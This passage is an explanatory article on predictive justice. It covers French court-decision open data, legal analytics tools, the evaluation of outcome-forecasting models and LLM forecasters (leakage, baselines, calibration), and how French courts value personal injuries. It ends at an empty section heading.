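# Predictive justice: using algorithms to forecast court outcomes and estimate damages

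## What predictive justice means and what the tools do

Predictive justice is the use of algorithms on past court decisions to forecast how a case will end or how much a court will award. A lawyer, an insurer or a company's legal department enters the details of a dispute (for a divorce, say, the length of the marriage and each spouse's income), and the software returns a chance of success, a likely amount, or both. Some judges have tried the same tools. Much of the argument over the practice has taken place in France, where a 2016 law provided for the release of most court decisions as public data and a group of start-ups planned to sell forecasts based on them.

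Lawyers have always told clients their chances, relying on training, memory and the few judgments they had time to read. In 2025, litigants brought 1.5 million new civil cases before France's main first-instance courts, excluding divorces and special procedures, according to the Ministère de la Justice's *Les tribunaux judiciaires* (2026). Software can process judgments on that scale, but Hyde, Delaborde and colleagues (2025) point out in *Droit et intelligence artificielle* that the odds now come from a program whose workings lawyers usually cannot check.

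### A disputed name

*L'open data des décisions de justice* (2017), written for the Ministère de la Justice by a mission chaired by the law professor Loïc Cadiet, contains the nearest thing to an official French definition. It defines "justice prédictive" as a set of instruments, developed by analysing large amounts of court data, for foreseeing the outcome of a dispute as far as possible, mainly by calculating probabilities. The mission kept the adjective in quotation marks because such software gives only the probability of a result.

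The CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, made a similar point in its 2018 ethical charter on artificial intelligence in courts. It distinguished prediction, which means announcing an event in advance, possibly through clairvoyance, from forecasting, which is based on observing data. The etymology is fair, but the objection is rather weak because statisticians routinely use "predict" for estimates based on data.

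Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier, in *Legal Metrics Extracted from Court Decisions* (2024), attribute the French term for predictive justice to a poor translation from English and suggest that "justice prévisible" (foreseeable justice) would have been better. The Conseil national des barreaux, the French national bar council, called predictive justice a marketing concept in *Legaltechs du domaine de la jurimétrie* (2020) and recommended the term "jurimétrie" (jurimetrics) instead. Most of the companies it interviewed also rejected the older term, though some kept using it to sell their products.

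Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier object to the bar's use of "jurimetrics" for a single commercial product, because the word covers any measurement of legal phenomena, including counts of new legislation and linguistic studies of judgments. Hyde and colleagues chose "justice prévisionnelle", roughly "forecasting justice", which is probably the most exact term. In English, "predictive justice" remains the usual term, and it does little harm if readers take "predictive" to mean "forecasting".

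The disagreement is about more than vocabulary. Moritz and Léonard (2020), in *Outils de « justice prédictive »*, studied the professions involved and found that some people meant by the term a strategic tool for anticipating how a judge will rule, while others meant a source of statistics about courts. The two groups will want quite different rules.

### Three functions

Hyde and colleagues sort the products by what they do. Some are search engines that take a description of a legal problem in ordinary language and return the most relevant past decisions. The user still has to read those decisions and estimate the chances of winning. Doctrine, one of the best-known French legal technology companies, mainly offered this kind of search, so the Conseil national des barreaux at first left it out of its study.

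Other products give statistics on past rulings. The user picks a type of dispute, narrows it with filters such as the claimant's age or length of service, and sees the average, median and range of the amounts courts awarded. JurisData Analytics, from the publisher LexisNexis, worked this way on appeal court decisions annotated by hand. LegalMetrics, from the publisher Lexbase, relied on automatic annotation. The Conseil national des barreaux noted that the results depend on this labelling. If the annotation missed a fact in a judgment, filtering on that fact removes the judgment from the results without the user knowing.

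The most ambitious function is to model a range of possible rulings in a single case. Case Law Analytics, a French start-up, used fewer decisions than the statistical tools did, but described each by up to several hundred criteria instead of about ten. It then returned the rulings of "100 virtual judges".

People confuse these functions, and the easiest mistake is to treat a statistic as a forecast. If a tool shows that 62% of past claimants won, that figure is the client's own chance of winning only if the client resembles those claimants in the ways that influenced the courts' decisions.

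### Forecast, recommendation and decision

In an invented case, a warehouse supervisor with nine years' service and monthly pay of €2,400 is dismissed for alleged poor performance and sues for unfair dismissal. A tool compares the claim with past ones and returns a 70% chance that the worker wins, with an award most likely between €11,000 and €17,000. This result, which is the same for every reader, is a forecast, meaning a statement about how a pending case will end, made only from information available before the decision.

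The employer's insurer has offered €6,000. The worker's lawyer multiplies 70% by the midpoint of €14,000 to get an average result of €9,800, subtracts €2,000 for the cost of continuing, and advises the worker to refuse. The insurer starts from the same €9,800, adds €3,000 for its own defence, and tells its claims handler to offer up to €12,000 if necessary. Each of these is a recommendation, which combines the forecast with one party's costs, aims and tolerance for risk, so it depends on whom it is for. A worker who cannot pay next month's rent, for example, might sensibly take the €6,000.

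To decide the case, the judge must find out whether this employer had a proper reason to dismiss this person, apply the law to that finding, and give reasons. The fact that 70% of similar claimants won is not evidence of how well the supervisor ran the warehouse. A ruling for the employer would not show that the forecast was wrong, because three in ten such claims are expected to fail.

Predictive justice in this sense concerns what a court will do, whereas recidivism tools, such as HART in the United Kingdom, estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. People often use the label for both. Euronews' *AI and predictive justice in Europe* (2019) moved straight from the risks of predictive justice to software that rates how dangerous a person is. *The use of artificial intelligence in the administration of justice* (2026) lists predictive justice and the sorting of offenders into risk groups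 as separate applications. That separation is right because researchers check a recidivism score against a person's later conduct and a litigation forecast against a later judgment, so a finding about the accuracy or bias of one is very little evidence about the other.

### How a model comes out of past decisions

The developer begins by collecting judgments. This already tilts the picture, because disputes that the parties settled leave no judgment behind.

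Next, people or software extract the facts and the result from each text. This is difficult because, as Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier explain, French judges follow no prescribed style, and their final orders may itemise every sum or give only a total. Anonymising the text sometimes removes the parties' age or sex too. Tables in the online versions become unintelligible strings of figures, and courts in France's Pacific territories award money in a different currency.

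The next step is fitting the model to the known results. One common method, logistic regression, gives each fact a weight, adds the weights into a total *s*, and turns the total into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Suppose, with invented weights, that every dismissal claim starts at −0.40, that the absence of a written warning adds 0.90, and that nine years' service adds 0.35. The supervisor's total is 0.85, which the formula converts to 70%. The computer adjusts the weights until these probabilities match past court decisions as closely as possible. The weights record correlations. They do not reproduce legal reasoning, as the CEPEJ stresses, and a model of this kind cannot distinguish a lawful argument from an unlawful one.

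The model should then be tested on cases decided after those it was fitted to. For example, a model fitted to judgments up to the end of 2022 could be tested on those of 2023 and 2024. Anyone relying on the tool will also be predicting later cases from earlier ones, and a new statute or a change in case law may have made the earlier decisions a poor guide. The test must also exclude anything written after the outcome was known, including the judgment's account of the facts, which the judge drafts with the result in mind. Software that works out who won from the finished judgment is doing outcome identification, although researchers have often reported this as prediction.

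Accuracy is the share of cases the tool gets right. It should be compared with a baseline, the accuracy reached by always guessing the most common outcome. If workers won 650 of 1,000 later dismissal claims, always guessing that the worker wins would score 65%. A tool that got 700 right would score 70%. That five-point gain may be worth having, but it is much smaller than "70% accurate" suggests. In a type of appeal that fails nine times in ten, a tool with 88% accuracy does worse than always predicting failure, which scores 90%. For sums of money, a reasonable test is whether the tool's average error in euros is smaller than the average error from always guessing the median past award.

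Calibration is how closely a tool's stated probabilities match the results. If the tool gave 200 claims a 70% chance, about 140 of them should succeed. If only 110 do, the actual success rate is 55%, and claimants' lawyers who trusted the figure may have turned down settlement offers they should have taken. A well-calibrated tool can still be useless for telling strong claims from weak ones. For example, if 650 of 1,000 claims succeed, a tool that gave every claim a 65% chance would be perfectly calibrated.

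### Why France

France published very few of its judgments before the reform. In 2016 the public website Légifrance published 10,313 new decisions of the Cour de cassation, the highest civil and criminal court, and 3,047 from the courts of appeal. According to figures in the 2017 report to the Ministère de la Justice, the civil and criminal courts issued nearly 3.9 million decisions that year, so the site published about one in 290.

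The Law for a Digital Republic of 7 October 2016 reversed the principle. Its articles 20 and 21 require the administrative and ordinary courts to make their decisions available to the public free of charge, a policy known as the open data of court decisions. Publication must respect the privacy of the people concerned and follow an analysis of the risk that someone could re-identify them. A 2018 law allowed algorithmic processing of the data, a 2019 law and a 2020 decree specified the conditions, and a 2021 order set the dates.

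Court decisions have been released slowly. Those of the Cour de cassation became openly available in autumn 2021, and the civil decisions of the courts of appeal followed in April 2022. The amended timetable reported in the textbook *Les institutions judiciaires* set deadlines of the end of 2024 for the commercial courts and 30 September 2025 for the main first-instance civil courts and the labour courts. The deadlines for criminal cases run to the end of 2027.

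Companies began selling these tools before most of the data was available. Predictice dates from 2016, and Case Law Analytics and JurisData Analytics from 2017. Dismissal claims start in the labour courts, but a tool such as JurisData Analytics drew on appeal decisions, which cover only the disputes that someone appealed. In 2020, consultants for the Conseil national des barreaux ranked twelve products from the western world. Half were French, but the study was for French lawyers and so favoured tools that handled French law. The consultants also found that the French market was neither large nor very profitable, and that a few big clients supplied most of the revenue.

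The Ministry of Justice also began developing its own damages estimator, DataJust. The 2019 law banned the profiling of individual judges. Hyde and colleagues report that by 2025 LegalMetrics no longer existed and LexisNexis intended to replace JurisData Analytics with a generative AI product.

### The arguments on each side

Moritz and Léonard found technology entrepreneurs and business lawyers broadly in favour of the tools, and traditional litigators and many trial judges more wary, with judges of the Cour de cassation readier than their colleagues to welcome more uniform rulings. Supporters argue that:

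- judges who can see what other courts award in similar cases will treat like cases more alike;
- parties with a realistic idea of the result will settle sooner and relieve crowded courts;
- people and businesses can plan better when they can foresee how courts will rule;
- the tools bring to light the work of the lower courts, which outsiders could hardly study before.

Opponents answer that:

- judges may drift towards the majority figure and stop looking at what is particular in each case;
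- forecasts drawn from old rulings discourage the unpromising claims through which the law changes;
- models trained on past decisions repeat the errors and biases in them;
- statistical models built on judgments that name the judge put pressure on that judge, a complaint the Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), a judges' union, has pressed;
- a litigant cannot properly contest a figure when the seller keeps the method secret;
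- an insurer or large employer can afford several tools and bring to the negotiation whichever figure suits it best.

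## Forecasting who will win a case

Most arguments for and against predictive justice assume that software can predict who is likely to win. For about ten years, researchers have published impressive accuracy figures, but most of these come from outcome identification, in which a program works from the finished judgment. Real forecasts are considerably less accurate.

Outcome identification is useful to a publisher that wants to tag 200,000 old judgments reliably as wins or losses. But a program's high score at labelling is very little evidence that it can forecast. The dismissed warehouse supervisor's lawyer must give advice before there is a judgment, using a claim form, the employer's reply and some personnel records.

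### How a judgment gives away its result

In 2016, Nikolaos Aletras and three colleagues published the study that made the field famous. They took 584 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, half of which had found a violation of the European Convention, removed the verdicts, and fitted a model to the words and phrases in the remaining text. It classified 79% of the judgments correctly; guessing would have scored 50%. The text included the court's summary of the facts, which they treated as a rough substitute for the complainant's original application.

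The court's summary is a poor substitute because it is published with a decision the court has already made. If the warehouse supervisor wins, the judge will probably mention that the employer sent no written warning and never looked into the missed targets, since those facts support the result. If the supervisor loses on the same evidence, the judge will dwell on the three meetings at which a manager raised the targets. Both accounts can be accurate, but a model that picks up the difference between them is detecting the judge's decision, which it could not do from the claim form. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that the material given to the model contains information about the answer it is supposed to predict.

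In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in 13,253 UK Employment Tribunal judgments covering 33,158 claims. For each claim, the models received a short description, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts in roughly 80 words. A language model wrote the summaries and was instructed to leave out the result. The researchers scored the models by macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives wins, losses and other results equal weight, regardless of how common each is.

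The best model scored 0.62, while law PhD students who specialised in employment law scored about 0.51 using the same summaries. The model's lead may be partly due to wording that revealed the result, which annotators found in 289 of the 1,128 test claims despite the instructions. All but one of the standard models did better on those claims than on the rest.

Watson and colleagues then had a language model mark which of the 5,000 three-word phrases used by one of their simpler models revealed the outcome. It marked 200, including "claimant failed to". A model restricted to these phrases scored 0.56, still better than the PhD students. When the researchers deleted the phrases and refitted the original model, it scored 0.616, almost the same as before.

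They conclude that judgments contain a genuine signal as well as phrases that give away the outcome, and that researchers can keep using them if they audit the text. Auditing is a good idea, but the evidence for the genuine signal is weaker than it looks because the list of giveaways is so rough. On a sample of 30 phrases, a law professor agreed with the language model's marking only 53% of the time, about the same as chance. One of the marked phrases, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the name of a common claim over wages. Deleting 200 phrases picked this way could leave many giveaways in the text.

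A cleaner test uses documents written before the judgment instead of the judgment itself. Watson and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Masha Medvedeva and others fitted models to such documents from the European Court. Performance dropped, but this may be partly because the earlier documents do not contain everything the judges went on to consider.

Even without leakage, a model's accuracy has to beat the baseline of always predicting the most common outcome. Chen (2018), in *Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights discussion*, pointed out that a follow-up study, also by Medvedeva and colleagues, did not. It reported 75% accuracy on average and 70% on future cases, but about 80% of the outcomes in the data were violations. Researchers often balance their samples, as Aletras and colleagues did, so that guessing scores only 50%. But a model that gets 75% of violations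 and 75% of non-violations right will score 75% on any mix of cases, so on the court's real mix it would be less accurate than always predicting a violation.

An average can also hide very poor performance on one kind of result. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2023) examined a leading model that had an F1 score of 75 out of 100 at identifying claims that succeeded, but only 10 at identifying claims the court rejected, which is worse than random. A redesigned model scored 24 on the rejected claims. Government lawyers, who mainly want to know which complaints will fail, would have learned almost nothing from either model.

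### Twelve papers out of 171

In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and Mcbride (2023) reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions, to see how common the problem was. They sorted the papers by the material each model used. Some models only had to find the verdict in the full text of a judgment. Others, like the 2016 model, sorted finished cases by result, using judgments from which researchers had cut the verdict. Only 12 papers (7%) forecast decisions, using material that existed before the court ruled.

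*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) states that the 12 studies also reported much lower accuracy, which it describes as unsurprising. The available documents may omit some of the context, results can depend on how a particular judge reads the arguments, and each jurisdiction supplies only a modest amount of data. Precedents and legislation also change, so old cases gradually become worse guides.

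Leakage is common in other sciences too, and Kapoor and colleagues put the number of affected papers in the hundreds. Legal researchers have a partial excuse, because courts publish judgments but seldom the documents filed before them. Researchers still mostly cannot access the UK Employment Tribunal's claim and response forms, and France's 2016 open data law covers decisions but not the parties' filings.

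### Forecasting from the file as it grows

In the United States, outsiders can obtain the filings themselves, which made possible the largest proper test so far. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of 102,721 civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in the state and federal courts of 12 states, with 835,190 filings and court orders in total. At each document, the researchers estimated how the case would end, using only the file up to that point, so a case with ten documents gets ten forecasts.

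The forecasts covered three outcomes: a win for the plaintiff (22% of cases), a loss (44%) and a settlement (34%). Most earlier work had left out settlements, which makes forecasting easier but less useful, because clients want to know whether the other side is likely to pay before trial.

A language model answers a fixed set of questions about each document (who the parties are, what they want, whether a motion to dismiss is pending) and writes a short summary. Another program converts the text and the summary into lists of 384 numbers, so that documents with similar contents get similar numbers. The researchers then find the 10, 50 and 1,000 finished cases that most resemble the file so far and record how often plaintiffs won in each group. If a customer sues a supermarket over a fall, and plaintiffs won 31 of the 50 most similar cases, 62% goes into the forecasting model as one feature.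 The past results of the judge and the law firms in similar cases go in too. Each document has 98 features in all.

Gradient-boosted decision trees turn the features into three probabilities. A decision tree is a short chain of questions, such as whether the defendant is a company and whether plaintiffs won more than half of the similar cases. Each path through the tree raises or lowers the probabilities slightly. The computer builds one small tree, works out where the probabilities are still wrong, and builds another to correct part of the error. It repeats this for 500 rounds.

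Lera and colleagues took more care than most to keep the outcome of a case out of the model's input. They removed the document recording the final result and everything filed on or after its date. They compared each case only with cases that had ended before it began. They fitted the model to the 80% of cases that began earliest and tested it on the remaining 20%, which came to 20,545 cases and 143,444 documents. They deliberately kept earlier rulings in the case, since any lawyer working on it would know about them. Some forecasts may therefore be easy because the judge has already ruled on most of the dispute.

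| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Always answering "settlement" | 45% |
| Basic features only (court, parties, type of claim, stage reached) | 58% |
| All 98 features | 61% |
| All features, combined by a random forest (a different way of using trees) | 63% |
| All features, in states left out of the training data | 54% |

The main result, 61%, is well above the 45% baseline but far below the eight in ten reported in 2016, although predicting one of three outcomes is harder than predicting one of two. Most of the improvement over the baseline comes from basic facts that a clerk could copy from the file. The text, similar cases, judge and lawyers together add three percentage points. The result falls to 54% in states outside the training data, which is a concern for anyone who plans to fit a model in one court system and sell it in another.

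The model is cautious about forecasting a win for the plaintiff. About 77% of those forecasts turn out to be correct, but among documents from cases that plaintiffs went on to win, it forecasts the win for only 40%. It forecasts settlement much more readily, identifying 84% of the documents from settled cases, but only 57% of its settlement forecasts are right.

The 61% is also calculated per document, so a case with forty filings counts forty times as much as a case with one. Long cases are harder to forecast, so the model probably gets somewhat more than 61% of cases right at the first filing.

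A small number of forecasts are far more accurate than the average. When the model put the probability of a plaintiff's win above 90%, it was right for 97% of documents, and when it put the probability of a loss above 90%, it was right for 95%. An insurer deciding how much money to set aside for a claim could use forecasts like these. But the model makes them for only about one document in twenty, and in the middle of the range it is right about half the time, so quoting the 97% alone gives a misleading picture of the study.

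The "loss" label also covers some settlements. Many parties settle in private and then tell the court only that the plaintiff is dropping the case. The record looks the same as any other dismissal, so Lera and colleagues had to code these cases as losses. An earlier study of two federal districts put the settlement rate at about two-thirds, roughly double the 34% in their data. Some of the plaintiffs whom the model correctly forecast to lose may have received a settlement payment.

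### Easy cases and hard ones

Lera and colleagues were more interested in the uncertainty left in each case than in the average score. They measured it by entropy, which is low when a forecast puts nearly all its probability on one outcome and high when it spreads the probability around. The formula, with natural logarithms, is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃).

A forecast of 70% for settlement, 20% for a loss and 10% for a win has an entropy of 0.80, the sum of the three terms 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230. A forecast of 95%, 3% and 2% has an entropy of only 0.23. Complete certainty gives 0, and three equal chances give the maximum of about 1.10. The average in the study lies between roughly 0.77 and 0.88, depending on the stage of the case, so a typical forecast is about as spread out as the first example.

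Tort claims, which cover injuries and other civil wrongs, were the easiest to forecast. Their entropy was 0.69 standard deviations below that of bankruptcy cases, the reference category. Disputes over property, intellectual property and business matters were the hardest, at 0.27 to 0.37 standard deviations above bankruptcy cases. Contract and employment cases fell in between. State courts were more predictable than federal ones, probably because they handle so many routine claims, and cases with a company on either side were less predictable than cases between individuals. Together, these characteristics explain 35% of the variation in entropy, so cases that share them can still differ greatly in how predictable they are.

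The forecast is usually confident if plaintiffs won most of the similar past cases, but less so if they won few. A win is then unlikely, but a loss and a settlement both remain quite possible, so the model splits the probability between them.

Lera and colleagues compared the full model with one that used only basic features and found that the extra information helped most where cases were least uncertain. They divided the test documents into fifteen groups by entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the easiest group, the two models disagreed on 3% of documents, and in those the full model was right 90% of the time and the basic one 2%. In the hardest group, they disagreed on 45% of documents, and the basic model was right very slightly more often.

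The contrast probably arises because some kinds of cases end more consistently than others. Suppose plaintiffs won 47 of the 50 cases most similar to a fall in a supermarket. A model that finds those cases can confidently predict a win for the plaintiff, while a model given only "tort, individual against company" would miss the pattern. Suppose also that 50 similar software licensing disputes ended in 17 wins, 16 losses and 17 settlements. Finding them takes just as much work but doesn't help the model predict how the next one will end. However, part of the contrast comes from the study's design. The researchers sorted the documents by the full model's own confidence, and a reasonably calibrated model will be right in most disagreements where it is very confident.

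Average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rises from roughly 0.77 for the first filings to 0.88 for the last ones, mostly because easy cases end early. A debtor who never replies to a claim loses within weeks, so that case isn't included in the later figures. A patent dispute that was uncertain on the first day may still involve new motions three years later. When Lera and colleagues compared cases of the same final length, the rise disappeared, and entropy stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84 throughout.

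On average, the forecasts get neither better nor worse as a case goes on. The lack of improvement is more surprising, because by the thirtieth document the parties have argued over the claim at length and a judge may have ruled on several motions. A client who pays for a forecast at the outset therefore has little reason to expect a much firmer one a year later just because the file is longer.

The data cannot show why the hard cases are hard. The law may leave the answer open, so that two competent judges with the same evidence could rule differently. Or the answer may depend on things that never reach the public file, such as a damaging email, a witness who performs badly, or a party that is running out of money. Either would produce the same uncertain forecast, but legal theorists care a great deal about which it is, because only the first would mean that the law is indeterminate. Lera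 and colleagues treat their figures as a lower limit on predictability, since somebody with more information could do better.

### The US Supreme Court

Researchers have tried to forecast the Supreme Court for much longer than ordinary courts. It hears about sixty cases a year, every filing is public, and the same nine justices hear nearly every case. But it is an odd court to learn from because the justices choose their cases and tend to choose decisions they suspect are wrong, so the party that appealed usually wins. The newsletter Legalytics puts that party's historical win rate at 66% or more, which is the baseline any forecasting method has to beat.

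Forecasts of individual votes also need to be scored separately from forecasts of case outcomes, because in a five-to-four decision a model can get eight of the nine votes right and still predict the wrong winner.

The more accurate forecasts have sometimes come from software and sometimes from people. For the term that began in October 2002, Theodore Ruger and colleagues compared 83 legal experts with a simple algorithm that used six facts about each case, such as its subject and the court it came from. The algorithm got 75% of the cases right, while the experts got 59% individually and 66% when their answers were pooled. Larger crowds did better in later years. One study found that a crowd could reach 80.8%, against about 62% for always guessing that the court would reverse, according to Legal Futures' *Crowdsourcing “can accurately predict court decisions 80% of time” says study*. The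 80.8% came from the best of several ways of combining the guesses, so it probably overstates the crowd's accuracy a little.

*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) presents the best-documented recent forecast. Language models first extract information from the lower court's decision, the parties' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument. Stiglitz then trained Llama 3.1, an openly available language model from Meta, on about a thousand decisions from 2010 onwards. For each new case, the trained model estimates the probability that each justice will vote to reverse. To forecast the result, a computer simulates the vote 10,000 times, allowing for the justices' tendency to vote together, and counts how often a majority reverses.

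Stiglitz tested the model on the term that began in October 2024. The model predicted 74% of votes and 82% of cases correctly. The crowd on FantasySCOTUS, a prediction website, got 81% of votes right but only 76% of cases. Predicting a reversal every time would have been right in 73% of cases.

There were only 56 cases, though, and the model was right in 46 of them, five more than the 41 that always predicting reversal would get right. With a sample this small, the model's true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It also heavily favours predicting reversal, and correctly predicted just seven of the 15 cases in which the court upheld the decision below. Stiglitz acknowledges that one term is thin evidence.

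The probabilities are probably more valuable than the score. On average, the model's stated chance of a vote to reverse differed from the actual reversal rate by about six percentage points, which is good calibration for a task like this. Stiglitz also reports the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where lower is better. The model scored 0.17 on votes, against 0.35 for predicting with certainty that every vote will be to reverse. That baseline is easy to beat, but the model also does better than giving every vote a 65% chance of reversal, the actual rate for the term, which would have scored about 0.23.

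Accuracy varied by subject, though the samples were again tiny. The model correctly predicted only six of ten criminal procedure cases. It correctly predicted 90% of the decisions issued in June, when the court usually releases its most controversial rulings. Stiglitz's explanation is that a case can be controversial without being uncertain, because the justices often divide along familiar lines.

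The design mostly avoids leakage. The training cases all come from earlier terms, and Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before the test term opened, so the model's training data cannot include the results. Stiglitz also left out the date of each decision, which some earlier models had used even though nobody knows it in advance. When one of those models was limited to facts known at the time of argument, its score for the 2024 term fell from 75% to 73%, the same as always predicting "reverse".

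A smaller risk remains in the first step, where Stiglitz used frontier language models to extract the information from the briefs. If the models' training data included news from 2025, their descriptions of what was at stake in a case could partly reflect its outcome. Stiglitz has since published forecasts for the following term before the court ruled, which avoids this problem.

### Language models as forecasters

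Asking a general-purpose language model to predict the winner from the documents is much cheaper, but it introduces a different form of leakage. Court decisions are public, and developers train their models on enormous quantities of public text, so the training data may include the judgment or a newspaper's account of it. Removing the verdict from the documents does not prevent this leakage.

Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the danger of memorisation with GPT-4, an OpenAI model whose original training data ended in September 2021. It solved most of the earlier problems from a programming competition site but failed on later ones, apparently because it had memorised many of the answers. Researchers can avoid this problem with court cases by testing a model only on decisions made after its training data ends and making sure it cannot look up the results online.

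Amit Haim and colleagues tried several language models on the Supreme Court's 2023 term. Stiglitz reports that the models got between 76% and 82% of cases right, slightly behind the human crowd that year. This appears to match the accuracy of Stiglitz's specially trained model. But the court had finished that term by July 2024, and any model with more recent training data could have learned the results. The figures are hard to compare with a real forecast without checking when each model's training data ends.

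In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. All four models were released before the term began, so their original training cannot have included the decisions. Stillwell and Harrington found some of the forecasts surprisingly accurate, but concluded that the usual scores exaggerate how well the models did. Much of the accuracy on individual votes reflected the ordinary division between conservative and liberal justices, so a person who knew that division would have predicted many of the same votes correctly without reading the briefs.

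The models also forecast too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases, which the court often decided on narrow technical grounds. Lawyers need the most help with this kind of case because the obvious political guess is wrong. The developers have since released stronger models that may do better, but testing this will require a new set of undecided cases.

Single demonstrations are much weaker evidence. Contributors to the National Law Review gave three commercial legal AI products the materials in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police access to phone location data, after the oral argument and before the decision. All three forecast a reversal, two by five votes to four and the third by seven to two. Publishing the forecasts before the decision was the right method because it ruled out leakage of the outcome. But the court reverses in about seven cases out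 of ten, so even three correct forecasts would give a buyer almost no evidence of the products' accuracy.

Research on forecasting in general gives a rough idea of how these models compare with people. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested the leading models of the time on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models' Brier scores appeared to beat those of the human crowd but were significantly worse than those of a group of expert forecasters. Those models are now well out of date, and Metaculus questions cover world events in general, so the result is little guide to how well current models would forecast a dispute over a dismissal.

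Far less evidence exists on how language models perform in the ordinary disputes that make up most courts' work. Watson and colleagues gave their employment tribunal summaries to DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download. It scored 0.47 without examples and 0.54 when given five solved cases, while the simple phrase-counting model, fitted to about 32,000 past claims, scored 0.62. Even DeepSeek's lower scores may be inflated, because the tribunal's judgments are public and its training data could have included some of the test cases.

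## Estimating damages from past awards

When a car knocks down a cyclist, the driver's insurer often accepts liability, so the two sides argue only about money and may not need a forecast of who will win. French law entitles the victim to compensation for the whole loss and nothing beyond it, but for most injuries no statute sets the amount, and the Cour de cassation leaves it almost entirely to the lower courts. As Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier point out, anyone who wants to know how much compensation courts give for an injury therefore has to study past awards.

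Judgments contain many figures, but many of them do not measure what the judge thought the injury was worth. Having these figures therefore does not necessarily make damages easier for software to predict than wins and losses.

### How a French court values an injury

Courts value each head of damage (each separate kind of loss) and add up the results. They generally take the heads from the Dintilhac list, named after the Cour de cassation judge who led the working group that produced it. The government made its request to the group in November 2004, according to Levy in *Question écrite n° 83913*, and the group reported in July 2005. The list is not law, and the government said in a written answer to a member of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that it saw no need to establish the list by decree.

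The *Référentiel indicatif de l'indemnisation du préjudice corporel des cours d'appel* (2024), published by the École nationale de la magistrature, the French training school for judges, lists 21 heads of damage for the injured person. It separates financial losses from personal ones, and losses before "consolidation" from those after it. Consolidation is the date from which treatment is unlikely to bring any quick and appreciable improvement. Wages lost during recovery and wages lost over the rest of a career are therefore separate heads. Relatives have their own heads, such as grief.

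A medical expert examines the victim, expresses lasting disability as a percentage, and rates suffering and disfigurement on scales from 1 to 7. These ratings help the judge but are not binding.

Suppose the cyclist is 45, with a lasting disability of 23% and suffering rated 4 out of 7. The school's guideline gives a value for each percentage point of disability, which rises with severity and falls with age. For this cyclist, the value is €2,465, so the disability comes to 23 × €2,465 = €56,695. For the suffering, the guideline gives a range of €8,000 to €20,000, and the judge chooses a figure based on details such as the number of operations. If the cyclist was completely incapacitated for two months and half incapacitated for three, a rate of €800 a month for complete incapacity adds €2,800.

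According to the guideline, each degree on the seven-degree scale is twice as bad as the one below, but the amounts don't double at each step. The middle of the range rises from €6,000 at degree 3 to €14,000 at degree 4, but only from €27,500 at degree 5 to €42,500 at degree 6. A model will therefore get the sums wrong if it treats the degrees as evenly spaced numbers or doubles the amount at each degree.

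Losses that recur every year need a further calculation. If the cyclist needs three hours of help a week for life, at €20 an hour, the cost is €3,120 a year. To turn this into a lump sum, the court multiplies it by the price of one euro a year for life:

price = S₁/(1 + r) + S₂/(1 + r)² + S₃/(1 + r)³ + …

S₁ is the chance that the victim is still alive after one year, S₂ the chance after two years, and so on, and r is the interest rate after inflation. The guideline lists published tables with rates of 0.30%, 0% and −1%. If the cyclist were certain to live exactly 30 more years, those rates would give prices of about 28.6, 30 and 35.2, and lump sums of roughly €89,400, €93,600 and €109,800.

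A court of appeal may use whichever table it finds most suitable, without consulting the parties. In this example, the choice of table changes the award by about €20,000, even if everyone agrees about the injury and the care. The award also depends on the victim's age, and the Cour de cassation has approved using the age on the day of the decision, according to a summary from the Conseil national des barreaux.

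Finally, the court deducts social security benefits that cover the same loss. Laforest (2025), in *Imputation de la rente accident du travail*, comments on a ruling of 6 November 2025 on the order of these steps. The judge must first value each head of damage, then deduct the benefits one head at a time.

### Guidelines that judges use but may not cite

Lawyers usually call the school's document the Mornet guideline, after Benoît Mornet, the judge most closely associated with it. It grew out of a regional guide that five courts of appeal produced in June 2008 and that FNUJA, a federation of young lawyers' associations, has put online. The first national version appeared in 2013, and judges from courts of appeal across the country contributed to the seventh, in 2024. The sums in it are indicative, so judges are free to depart from them.

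ONIAM, the public body that compensates victims of certain medical accidents, has a separate guideline for the offers it makes out of court. If a victim sues instead, a judge sets the sum. ONIAM also converts annual losses into lump sums using an official mortality table and an interest rate set by ministerial order, so its lump sum for the same annual loss can differ from a court's.

Judges may consult a guideline, but they may not give it as the reason for an award. Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier cite Cour de cassation rulings from 2012 and 2019 on this point. The judge has to value the particular victim's loss, and a standard amount for people of the same age with the same rating does not obviously do so. Both victims and insurers can invoke the rule. In a case that reached the Cour de cassation (2024), an insurer challenged an €80,000 award for harm to a person's career because the court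 of appeal had described it as a flat-rate valuation.

The ban makes the guidelines' influence hard to measure, so researchers look for awards that match the published sums. Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier describe a 2016 study of appeal decisions from 2011 to 2013, which found signs that the administrative courts used the ONIAM guideline and the ordinary courts used the Mornet guideline. Awards for suffering and disfigurement matched Mornet fairly clearly, but the study did not establish a match for lasting disability. Tables for converting annual losses are much easier to trace because judges often name the one they used.

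The École nationale de la magistrature rejects compensation scales as abstract and rigid, but it publishes a table of 180 point values for lasting disability, which it calls a consensus of case law. Judges can ignore the table, which legally distinguishes it from a scale, but it calculates awards in much the same way. For a victim with a 23% disability, the table gives €56,695 if consolidation (the point at which the injury stabilises) occurs at age 50, and €47,380 if it occurs at 51.

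### Averages, regressions and virtual judges

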